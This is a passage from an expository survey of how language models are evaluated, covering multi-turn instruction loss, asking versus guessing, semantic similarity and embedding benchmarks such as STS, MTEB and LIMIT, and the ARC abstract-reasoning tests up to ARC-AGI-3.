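| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
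| One piece per message, then a final message with every piece | 66.5% | 76.6% |

By the end of the conversation in the last row, the model has the same information that it receives in a single message in the second row. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, probably because its own earlier attempts were still in the prompt. This suggests that a user who is not making progress should start a new conversation and put everything in the first message.

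These results date from May 2025, and the newest models tested included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models of late 2026 may lose much less. The simulated conversations were also artificial, since real users often give several details at once and don't always supply everything the task needs. But splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

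### Is guessing what users want?

A model that guesses which reading the user meant saves them a step. Most people who ask about the weather in Paris mean Paris, France, and would be annoyed to be asked whether they meant Paris, Texas. If the guess is wrong, the user can say so.

Models' poor detection of ambiguity supports this defence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and a model recognises 70% of these but also flags 60% of the clear ones, roughly as some of the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* did. If it asked for clarification every time it flagged a question, it would ask 620 times, 480 of them unnecessarily. The results for precise and unwilling users in ClarifyMT-Bench suggest that this is a real risk.

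Tang and colleagues offer another argument for answering directly. They propose that a model should ask which reading the user meant only if it can answer at least two of them, since a model that can answer only for the 2016 film has no alternative to offer. This is sensible given the model's limits, but it could leave a user who meant the 1967 film with a confident wrong answer. It also overlooks cases where a model can identify the older film but not its cast, and could still state which film its answer is about.

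The strongest evidence against guessing is that later corrections may not work. If models hold on to their first assumptions, as Laban and colleagues found, a wrong guess can spoil the rest of the conversation. This does little harm when the user asks about a film, but much more when they ask for a program or a long report. Users also can't correct a guess they don't notice, and someone who has never heard of the 1967 film has no reason to doubt the answer "Scarlett Johansson".

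None of these studies asked real users what they preferred. Su and Cardie suspect that models learn to answer directly because human raters reward answers that seem helpful during training. If so, people like direct answers when they first read them, but a rater who judges a single response isn't affected if the model guessed wrong. A better test would let people finish real tasks with a model that guesses, one that asks and one that states its assumption as it answers, and then compare the results and the time they took.

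## Can models judge how close two texts are in meaning?

Two texts can mean nearly the same thing but share few words, like the two accounts of the library vote that had a BLEU score of 0. Search engines and duplicate detectors have to recognise such pairs. Similarity is mutual and comes in degrees, whereas entailment may hold in only one direction. In 2023, Chang and colleagues concluded that language models were poor at semantic understanding, based on two studies, only one of which tested similarity.

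### Asking a model or comparing embeddings

The direct way is to put both texts in a prompt and ask a model to rate their similarity in meaning, say from 0 to 5. The model has to run once for every pair, so comparing one question with a million documents takes a million runs.

Embeddings avoid most of that computation. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers once, and a program then compares the lists. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built such a model from Gemma 4, an ordinary language model. Google changed the network so that each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The network outputs 512 numbers per token. The software averages these over the whole text, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales them so that the vector they form has length 1.

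Further training brings matching texts together. In its simplest form, each training example has a query, a text that matches it and several that don't, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −ln[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity of a wrong pair, and τ is a constant. L is close to 0 when the matching text is much closer to the query than all the others.

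"Similarity" here means cosine similarity, the measure that Jiang and colleagues used to compare chatbot answers. Suppose three sentences have these invented embeddings:

- A, "The council voted narrowly to close the library": (2, 2, 1)
- B, "By a slim margin, councillors decided to shut the library": (2, 1, 2)
- C, "The soup was cold": (−2, 1, 2)

Each list has length 3, because its squares add up to 9, so we add up the products of matching positions and divide by 3×3:

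cos(A, B) = (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

cos(A, C) = (2×(−2) + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 0

### Scoring a system against human ratings

In a semantic textual similarity (STS) test, people rate pairs of sentences, often from 0 to 5, and a system gives each pair a score. Testers then compute the Spearman correlation, which measures whether the two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order. Without ties, the formula is

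ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Say people rate five pairs 4.8, 3.5, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2, and their cosines are 0.93, 0.81, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.66. The second and third pairs have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Benchmarks usually report this as 90.

The correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, so the system isn't penalised for giving the least similar pair in the example a cosine of 0.66. A company that wants to delete duplicates also needs a cut-off above which two texts count as the same, and a high correlation doesn't provide one.

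### The two studies of 2023

*EvEval* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gave models an event and asked which of two others was closer to it in meaning. The right choice shared fewer words with the event than the wrong one did. For "They begin negotiations", the right choice was "People start talks" and the wrong one was "They begin career". The study also tested whether models knew which events are plausible and how events relate to each other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. BLOOMZ is an open model trained to follow instructions.

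| Task | Guessing | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, 8 examples | BLOOMZ, zero-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more similar event | 50 | 65.4 | 75.3 | 81.0 | not given |
| Pick the more plausible event | 50 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 88.3 | not given |
| Pick the cause or effect | 50 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Judge which event came first | 50 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 80.6 |
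| Pick what a person wants to do next | 33 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 72.6 |
| Pick the end of a short story | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 91.3 |
| Pick the next event in a bare list | 20 | 32.7 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 64.6 |

Tao and colleagues concluded that models understood single events but had a limited grasp of the similarity between them, and that instruction training did not improve that grasp enough. BLOOMZ's score is evidence against the last point. BLOOM scored 43.3% on the similarity test, and BLOOMZ, a version of it fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, scored almost 38 points higher, although its training may have included similar tasks. Eight examples also raised ChatGPT's score by 10 points, so part of its zero-shot failure was probably because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of similarity the test measured.

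The similarity test had no human baseline, so it is unclear how far 81% falls short of human performance. The models' weakness at ordering events in time is better established, because fine-tuned models scored much higher on the same items. The bare lists are less convincing evidence of a weakness. In one, the model had to continue "Canada agrees. Canada pays." and six similar statements, with options including "Canada seems" and "Canada advises".

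*The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023), the second study, tested whether models can judge if a pair of nouns makes sense as a phrase. This measures how models combine the meanings of words, not how they compare texts. The phrases came from earlier research in which 150 people rated them from 0 (no sense) to 4 (complete sense). Most of the nonsense phrases were sensible ones reversed, such as "ball beach". Riccardi and Desai dropped phrases with middling ratings, which left 1,768.

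A model's rating counted as a failure if a rating that far from the human average had less than a 5% chance of coming from a person. GPT-4 failed on 23.4% of the phrases, Bard on 42.7% and GPT-3.5 on 49.3%. The models rated most phrases a 2 or a 3, so the failures could have come from using the scale differently than people did. In a second version of the test, the models therefore had to judge only whether each phrase made sense. Averaged over meaningful and nonsense phrases, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time, and Bard and GPT-3.5 about 60%. GPT-4 reached 90% on the 868 phrases that people agreed about most.

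Riccardi and Desai say that GPT-4 still did significantly worse than people on this version, but nobody had asked people the yes-or-no question. Their statistical test only compared the number of phrases GPT-4 called sensible with the number that counted as sensible under the earlier ratings. It did not check whether they were the same phrases.

According to the University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024), newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1 Pro, also did poorly at the ratings. In a Sun Journal article, Desai writes that people gave "cake apple" an average rating of about 1, while every model rated it between 2 and 4. He concedes that the task has no objectively right answer and that someone could call a beach covered with balls a "ball beach". A model that rates whether a phrase could mean something will disagree with people who rate whether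 anyone uses it, even if both understand the individual words.

### Newer models and MTEB

Current models rate similarity much better than the 2023 findings suggest. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on ten STS datasets. The language models rated each pair directly, zero-shot, while for the embedding models a program computed the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average Spearman correlation of 88.5, a statistical tie with the best embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, at 88.8. The weakest language model scored 81.0.

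Many of these datasets are about a decade old and their labels are public, so both kinds of system may have scored higher because they saw the labels in training. The datasets also contain ordinary pairs rather than ones chosen to mislead, so a score of 88 doesn't show that a model would pass the test with the negotiations.

Embedding models are far cheaper for about the same quality. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 37 tasks in the study cost $154, compared with 11 cents for an embedding model with nearly the same overall score. A model with only 212 million weights scored 87.0 on STS, and running it on all the tasks cost about a cent.

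The 37 tasks come from MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which is the usual way to compare embedding models. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes a version with 58 datasets in eight categories, including STS, search, sorting texts into given classes and grouping them without labels. The suite has since grown to 162 tasks in more than 250 languages.

A model's overall MTEB score is a poor guide to how well it judges similarity. In the tests by El Assadi and colleagues, Salesforce's SFR-2 was the best of all 36 models at classification, with 90.8, but scored only 77.9 on STS, below all ten language models. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) points out that rankings also depend on how the scores are combined. In Google's own results on the multilingual version of MTEB, for example, EmbeddingGemma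 2 beats its 2025 predecessor by 61.4 to 61.2 if every dataset counts equally, but loses by 53.8 to 54.3 if every category does. On English it is about a point behind by either method, though it gained ten points on code. The best model with under a billion weights in Google's comparison scored about 71 on English.

### Pairs that mislead embeddings

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, found that embedding models detect negation more easily than other small changes to a sentence, even though a negated sentence keeps almost all the words and general content of the original. Their program took an English sentence and its translation into another language, then changed one feature of the English. A model passed if it placed the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one, which would happen half the time by chance.

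In one case, the original was "The doctor believes the treatment works", the altered version changed "believes" to "doesn't believe", and the translation was in a variety of Romansh, a small Swiss language. Besides negation, the program swapped who did what to whom, replaced words with their opposites ("good" with "bad") and replaced words with broader ones ("penguin" with "bird"). Negation was the easiest change to detect in all three datasets. The other three changes had no consistent order of difficulty.

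The scores for swapped roles may even overstate the models' ability, because some swaps produced nonsense that a model can reject without identifying who did what. For example, one swap turned a sentence about tidal forces and dark matter into a statement about "the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken".

Accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs in which the program changed only one sentence. Averaging over all the tokens is a likely reason, since one changed word makes up a small part of a long text. The models did best in languages with a lot of text online, so some of the errors reflect poor knowledge of the other language rather than a failure to detect the change in meaning. All the main models had fewer than 600 million weights, and larger ones could score better on a purely English test.

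Rewording can also change the scores when the meaning stays roughly the same. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model paraphrase, shorten, lengthen or translate the texts in existing benchmarks. Across 11 embedding models, the average score on English datasets fell by 8.4 points. Without translation, which is unfair to models built only for English, it fell by 4.6 points. In three families of models, larger versions scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores fell by about as much.

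The rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop. For one STS dataset, Frank and Afli had people rate pairs before and after rewriting. The averages barely moved, but the ratings of individual pairs changed by 0.4 to 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If the rewriting really changed how similar the texts were, even a perfect system would correlate less well with the old labels. If the raters were simply inconsistent, more of the drop is due to the embedding models.

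### Similar in what respect?

Of the reviews "The pasta was superb", "The pasta was dreadful" and "The film was superb", the first two are closest in subject, and the first and third are closest in opinion. A single cosine similarity for each pair can't capture both rankings, even if the model understands all three reviews perfectly.

A user who asks a model directly can name the aspect that matters. Embedding models offer a partial substitute: a short label describing the task, placed before the text. EmbeddingGemma 2, for instance, marks a search query with "task: search result". But companies usually compute their documents' embeddings before they know what a user will want to compare.

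Sometimes it takes reasoning to see the relevant similarity between two texts. BRIGHT is a collection of search problems of this kind. In some, the system is given a programming exercise and must find others that use the same technique, even if their stories differ. El Assadi and colleagues had an embedding model pick a shortlist for each query and a language model reorder it. This raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1 on a 0-to-100 scale that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. On BEIR, a more conventional set of search tasks, the embedding model alone scored 63.1, higher than the best combination with reordering, which scored 60.3.

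People don't have a fixed standard for scoring similarity either. Frank and Afli's raters gave one sample of original sentence pairs an average score of 2.81, while the official labels for the same pairs averaged 2.37. An overall shift like this doesn't affect a correlation, but it can change which texts a program merges if a developer has told it to merge everything above 2.5.

### A limit on search with embeddings

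An embedding-based search engine compares the query's list of numbers with each document's list and returns the closest few documents. Many systems also use this method to find documents to put in a model's prompt. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that no model using lists of a fixed length can return every possible combination of documents as the top results.

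Suppose a query should return k of n documents. There are C(n, k) ways to choose those k documents, and each possible set needs a query that ranks its members above all other documents. Weller and colleagues require every document in the set to have a cosine similarity to the query at least 2γ higher than that of any document outside it, which leaves room for noise and rounding.

Now take two different sets. Some document i belongs only to the first, and some document j only to the second. The first query must score i clearly above j, and the second must do the reverse, so the two queries can't be close together. The proof shows that they must be at least 2γ apart. We can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any two overlapping. All the queries have length 1, so all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power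 of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), embeddings need at least 521 dimensions to return any possible set of 100 documents from 10 million. For sets of 1,000, the minimum is 4,257, slightly more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in common research use. But for sets of two, it is only 14. The theorem also covers every possible set, including many that no user would ask for.

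Real systems need more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues removed the language model and used an algorithm to adjust the lists of numbers directly until every pair of documents ranked highest for some query. No real model is likely to match this best case. They extrapolated from small experiments that 768 dimensions would be enough to handle all pairs of about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs of about 250 million. The curve fits the small experiments well, but these figures are far outside the range they tested.

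The LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 invented people, each with a short list of things they like. Its 1,000 questions have the form "who likes X?", and each has two right answers. The right answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group. Leading embedding models, including Gemini's and Qwen's, struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. When the search was limited to the 46 people, the best model's top two results contained fewer than 60% of the right answers.

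The theorem doesn't explain these failures. By its formula, 1,000 different sets need only three dimensions, and the direct optimisation handled all pairs of the 46 people with 12. The models had at least 1,024. Scores rose with the number of dimensions, but most of the problem must lie in how the models turn such texts into numbers. Fine-tuning a model on similar questions about other likes raised the share of right answers in its top ten from near zero to only 2.8%.

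Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, got all 1,000 questions right when given them and the 46 descriptions in one prompt. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, scored almost perfectly on the full dataset. But replacing the liked items in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", lowered BM25's score by 89% and that of Qwen's embedding model by 39%.

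## Can models find a rule they have not been taught?

A model that compares two texts can draw on word meanings it learned in training. Tests of abstract reasoning try to remove that help by giving each item its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples and apply to a new case.

The best-known test of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the same hidden rule turns each input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and must produce its output. Models usually receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. In the invented puzzle below, 0 is black, 3 is green, 6 is magenta, and a slash marks the start of a new row.

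| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 000 / 030 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 |
| Example 2 | 600 / 000 / 003 | 000 / 000 / 603 |
| Test | 306 / 600 / 000 | ? |

In the first example, a green cell moves from the middle row to the bottom row, so the rule could be "every coloured cell moves down one row". The second example rules this out, because the magenta cell moves down two rows and the green one stays at the bottom. "Coloured cells fall as far as they can" fits both examples. In the test grid, the magenta cells in the left and right columns fall to the bottom, and the green cell lands on top of the left one, so the answer is 000 / 300 / 606.

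Neither example shows one cell landing on another. People fill that gap with what they know about solid objects, and ARC allows for this kind of knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists what the puzzles assume, such as that objects persist, how to count, and what symmetry is. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

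### The models of 2023

For abstract reasoning, Chang and colleagues relied on *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023). Gendron's team turned several visual and symbolic tests into text. The table shows how often GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, answered correctly.

| Task | GPT-4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an ARC puzzle | 11.9% | not multiple choice |
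| Change a list the way four examples do | 51.4% | not multiple choice |
| Find which items in a list matter and what to do with them | 17.7% | not multiple choice |
| Continue a pattern of shapes | 41.0% | not multiple choice |
| Continue the same pattern, with eight options | 69.7% | 12.5% |
| Work out whether a light is on, off or impossible to tell | 27.2% | 33% |

The paper's title fits the ARC result much better than it fits the 69.7% result. GPT-4 did strangely badly on the light puzzles, scoring below chance and below GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019 that got 37.1%. When the same puzzles used numbers instead of verbal descriptions, GPT-4 got 51.2%. A model that writes its answer freely also gets no credit for a reply outside the permitted options, so format probably caused part of this failure, as it did with natural language inference.

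Gendron and colleagues report that methods that had improved reasoning on other tasks helped little here. Instruction training, for example, mainly taught models what an answer should look like. The base model LLaMA often ignored the question and made up more examples, which didn't follow the rule either. Instruction-trained versions tried to answer but still missed the pattern.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, took tasks that models did well and changed one assumption in each. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, 27 + 62 = 100. The right column adds up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, which brings the left column to nine as well. The procedure is otherwise the same. GPT-4 and the other models often managed some of the changed tasks, but they did consistently worse than on the familiar versions.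 They had evidently learned something tied to base 10 rather than addition in general. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that a model is reciting.

### From o3 to nearly full marks

Bigger models did not solve ARC. According to Chollet and colleagues, language models grew more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score rose only from 20% to about 34%. GPT-4o scored 5% when answering directly.

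Scores jumped in December 2024 with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC, tested it on 100 unpublished puzzles (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). With six sampled answers per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. The extra samples therefore cost roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

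These costs are token counts multiplied by a list price of $80 per million tokens. Chollet and colleagues instead report costs of $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. It later released a different version, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

In 2025 the foundation published ARC-AGI-2, and the original set became ARC-AGI-1. The format stayed the same, but the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole with its shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. The released o3 scored 3% on the new set in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise.

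Eighteen months later, the best model scored close to full marks. The table gives scores on ARC-AGI-2. The first figure after o3 comes from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, and those for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025). Those for commercial models in 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list costs. Faisal (2026) reports the score of that year's competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

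| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement system | 54% | about $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
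| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | about $0.42 or less |

Competition entries face much tighter limits than commercial models. They run without internet access, so they can't use GPT or Claude, and ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code. The last cost in the table is based on the compute limit of $50 for 120 puzzles given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The competition's puzzles are also fully private, while those used for commercial models are only "semi-private" because testers have to send them to the companies' servers.

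ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now both saturated. Ten entries in ARC Prize's 2026 table score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a saturation index of 1, the maximum under Akhtar and colleagues' formula. The top five on ARC-AGI-2 score between 93.8% and 95.8%, which gives an index of about 0.96. Not every new model scores this high. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

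### How do people score?

The human baseline for the first version was originally two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 1,700 people online for *H-ARC* and got much lower average scores. Each person attempted up to five of the 800 public puzzles, so about ten people saw each one. On the harder half, the average person solved 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the people on that half dropped out early, so the three-attempt figure could be anywhere from 56% to 69%, depending on how they would have done on the puzzles they skipped. All but 10 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

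For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 407 people $115 to $150 to attend in-person 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. It kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. Its claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore about the group as a whole. Individuals succeeded in 75% of their attempts when Chollet and colleagues counted by puzzle, and in 66% when they counted by test grid (some puzzles have more than one).

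The two kinds of figure are easy to reconcile. If five people each have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − 0.34⁵ − 5 × 0.66 × 0.34⁴ ≈ 0.95

So a panel of ordinary solvers would solve 95% of the puzzles even with the hardest ones included. GPT-6.2 scores far above the average participant and about the same as such a panel. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (December 2025) described a score of 75% on the public puzzles as well beyond human level, but that score was exactly average by the count per puzzle.

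### Propose, check, revise

ARC has a feature that most writing tasks lack. The examples come with their answers, so a solver can test a rule before using it. Systems that exploit this run what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. On the invented puzzle, it could go like this:

1. The model reads the examples and writes a short program that moves every coloured cell down one row.
2. The harness runs the program on both example inputs. The first output matches. The second doesn't, because the magenta cell has stopped in the middle row.
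3. The harness shows the model the mismatch. The model writes a new program, which erases each coloured cell and paints the bottom cell of its column in the same colour.
4. This program reproduces both examples, so the harness runs it on the test input and submits the result.

The result is wrong because the program paints the bottom-left cell green and then magenta, so the green cell disappears and the output is 000 / 000 / 606. Passing every available check doesn't guarantee the right rule. Systems reduce this risk by writing many programs and submitting the most common outputs.

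LeGris and colleagues describe a similar early system. It had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs, correct some of its own mistakes and put the results to a vote. It solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles in two attempts, compared with the 5% that GPT-4o got by answering directly. The public puzzles are easier than the unpublished ones, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. ARC Prize wrote after the o3 test that extra computing power could never have got such results out of GPT-4. That may be true of a 75% score, but this system reached more than half that score with an ordinary model.

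Later systems kept the best attempts and built on them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe two in *ARC Prize 2025*. Jeremy Berman's system has the model write and improve rules in plain English. Eric Pang's uses Python and saves useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Pang's scored 77.1% and 26.0%. Pang's system cost an estimated $2.56 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1.

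Poetiq, a startup, raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% by running the model in a loop. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so each additional puzzle solved cost about $130.

Reasoning models also do some of this without an outside harness. In one passage that ARC Prize quotes, Claude Opus 4.5 stops to "verify the center point at row 9, column 15". How much a model does this depends on its settings as well as the puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while its Deep Think mode used 138,000 on it.

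In late 2025, ARC Prize thought better engineering would be enough to reach high accuracy on these puzzles, but doing so cheaply would take new scientific ideas. A year later, four teams scored above 85% within the competition's limits, according to Faisal. One 2026 entry suggests that engineering went further than expected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a model write and test programs separately, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

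Frieder's model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need about 350 gigabytes, far more than the four modest graphics cards available could hold. The system drops parts of the network and stores many of the remaining weights in three bits each. Frieder credits the score to many such choices rather than to any single one. The running cost excludes what Alibaba spent on training the model.

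### Training a network on the puzzle

Some systems do without a large model altogether. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with a new network of 76,000 weights set at random, and trains it on that puzzle alone. The training looks for the shortest description of the grids:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs

In the invented puzzle, the two example outputs have 18 cells in total. With ten possible colours, each cell takes log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so listing them all takes about 60 bits. Suppose the rule "move down one row" takes 18 bits to write but gets three cells wrong. Correcting each one takes about 7.5 bits (4.2 for the position and 3.3 for the colour), which brings the total to about 41 bits. If "fall as far as possible" takes 20 bits and needs no corrections, it is the shortest of the three descriptions. In CompressARC, an algorithm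 adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce a similar total, without writing out any rules. The network then fills in the missing grid.

CompressARC also guesses, checks and revises, but its "program" is a set of weights that nobody can read. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and, according to Chollet and colleagues, about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

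Networks that learn from many puzzles at once do better. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and revises its answer up to 16 times, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same scores by training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and the whole run cost 67 cents. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

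NVARC, the 2025 winner, falls between the two approaches. It started with a pretrained model and trained it further on each new puzzle's examples. Case and Danger combined NVARC with a program search that uses no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Their search alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Together the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the search must be solving some puzzles that NVARC misses.

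Unlike NVARC, the networks trained from scratch learned from grid puzzles alone, without any internet text. Their results make it hard to argue that solving ARC requires a vast store of knowledge, but they score far below the large models on ARC-AGI-2.

### Have the models just practised?

While checking Gemini 3, ARC Prize found a sign that models are familiar with ARC. The prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but Gemini's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3)". The digit 3 means green only by ARC's convention, so ARC material must have been in the training data. ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, though it could not tell how much, or whether developers had intended it.

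Keeping the test puzzles secret does not remove this advantage, because each secret puzzle has its own rule but draws on the same kinds of ideas as the public ones. Vakde says every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Developers can also produce practice puzzles in bulk, and NVARC used artificial puzzles heavily.

The scores can be defended. ARC's makers published the training puzzles so that solvers could learn the format and the basic ideas, and the people in the human tests also had a tutorial. Knowing the format was not enough in 2025, when o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although the two look the same. What models have gained since then therefore includes more than familiarity with the format and the meaning of its digits.

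A model's training could still include a great deal of practice. Someone who solves a new grid puzzle after working through 100,000 others has found a rule that nobody taught them, but has shown less than someone who solves it after a single tutorial. The 2026 scores are good evidence that models can combine familiar ideas in new ways, but weaker evidence that they can pick up an unfamiliar kind of problem as quickly as a person. Researchers could test this by applying Wu and colleagues' method to ARC and changing how the puzzles look, for example by replacing the grids with networks of linked dots. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, is a much bigger change of this kind.

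A solver can also succeed without much reasoning if brute force works on the puzzles. In the first ARC competition in 2020, no team solved more than 20% of the private puzzles, but at least one team solved each of 49% of them, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of combinations. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this approach. The program that won in 2020 scores 17% on the first version and 1.6% on the second.

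### Right answers from the wrong rule

A program that paints the bottom cell of each column would pass the invented puzzle if the test grid had only one coloured cell per column. The score would not reveal that the program lacked any rule about falling.

In 2025, Claas Beger and colleagues tested o3 and other models on ConceptARC, a collection of simple puzzles, each built around one concept, such as inside and outside. The models had to state the rule as well as draw the output grid. When the puzzles came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept less often and relied more often on surface details that happened to work. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, but models often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Scoring only the output grid can therefore overstate a model's ability to abstract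 on text puzzles and understate it on image puzzles.

If two rules fit all the examples, the solver can't know which one the puzzle's author intended, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. People sometimes choose unintended rules too. But people and models saw the same examples, so ambiguity alone can't explain why models missed the intended rule more often. The rule a model states may also differ from whatever produced its answer.

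Checking whether a system has found the rule is easier when it writes a program, because anyone can run the program on new grids. For the falling puzzle, one extra grid with two coloured cells in the same column would be enough.

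## Can models learn how a new situation works while acting in it?

An ARC grid puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. In daily life, people often have to find the evidence themselves, for example by pressing the buttons of an unfamiliar coffee machine and watching what happens. In 2023, Chang and colleagues listed rapid adaptation to changed circumstances as a weakness of language models. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests this ability directly. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of games that come without instructions, rules or a stated goal.

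### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small games, of which 25 are public. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, selects undo or clicks a cell. The game then shows the next frame, and nothing moves while the player is thinking. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explains only how to reply.

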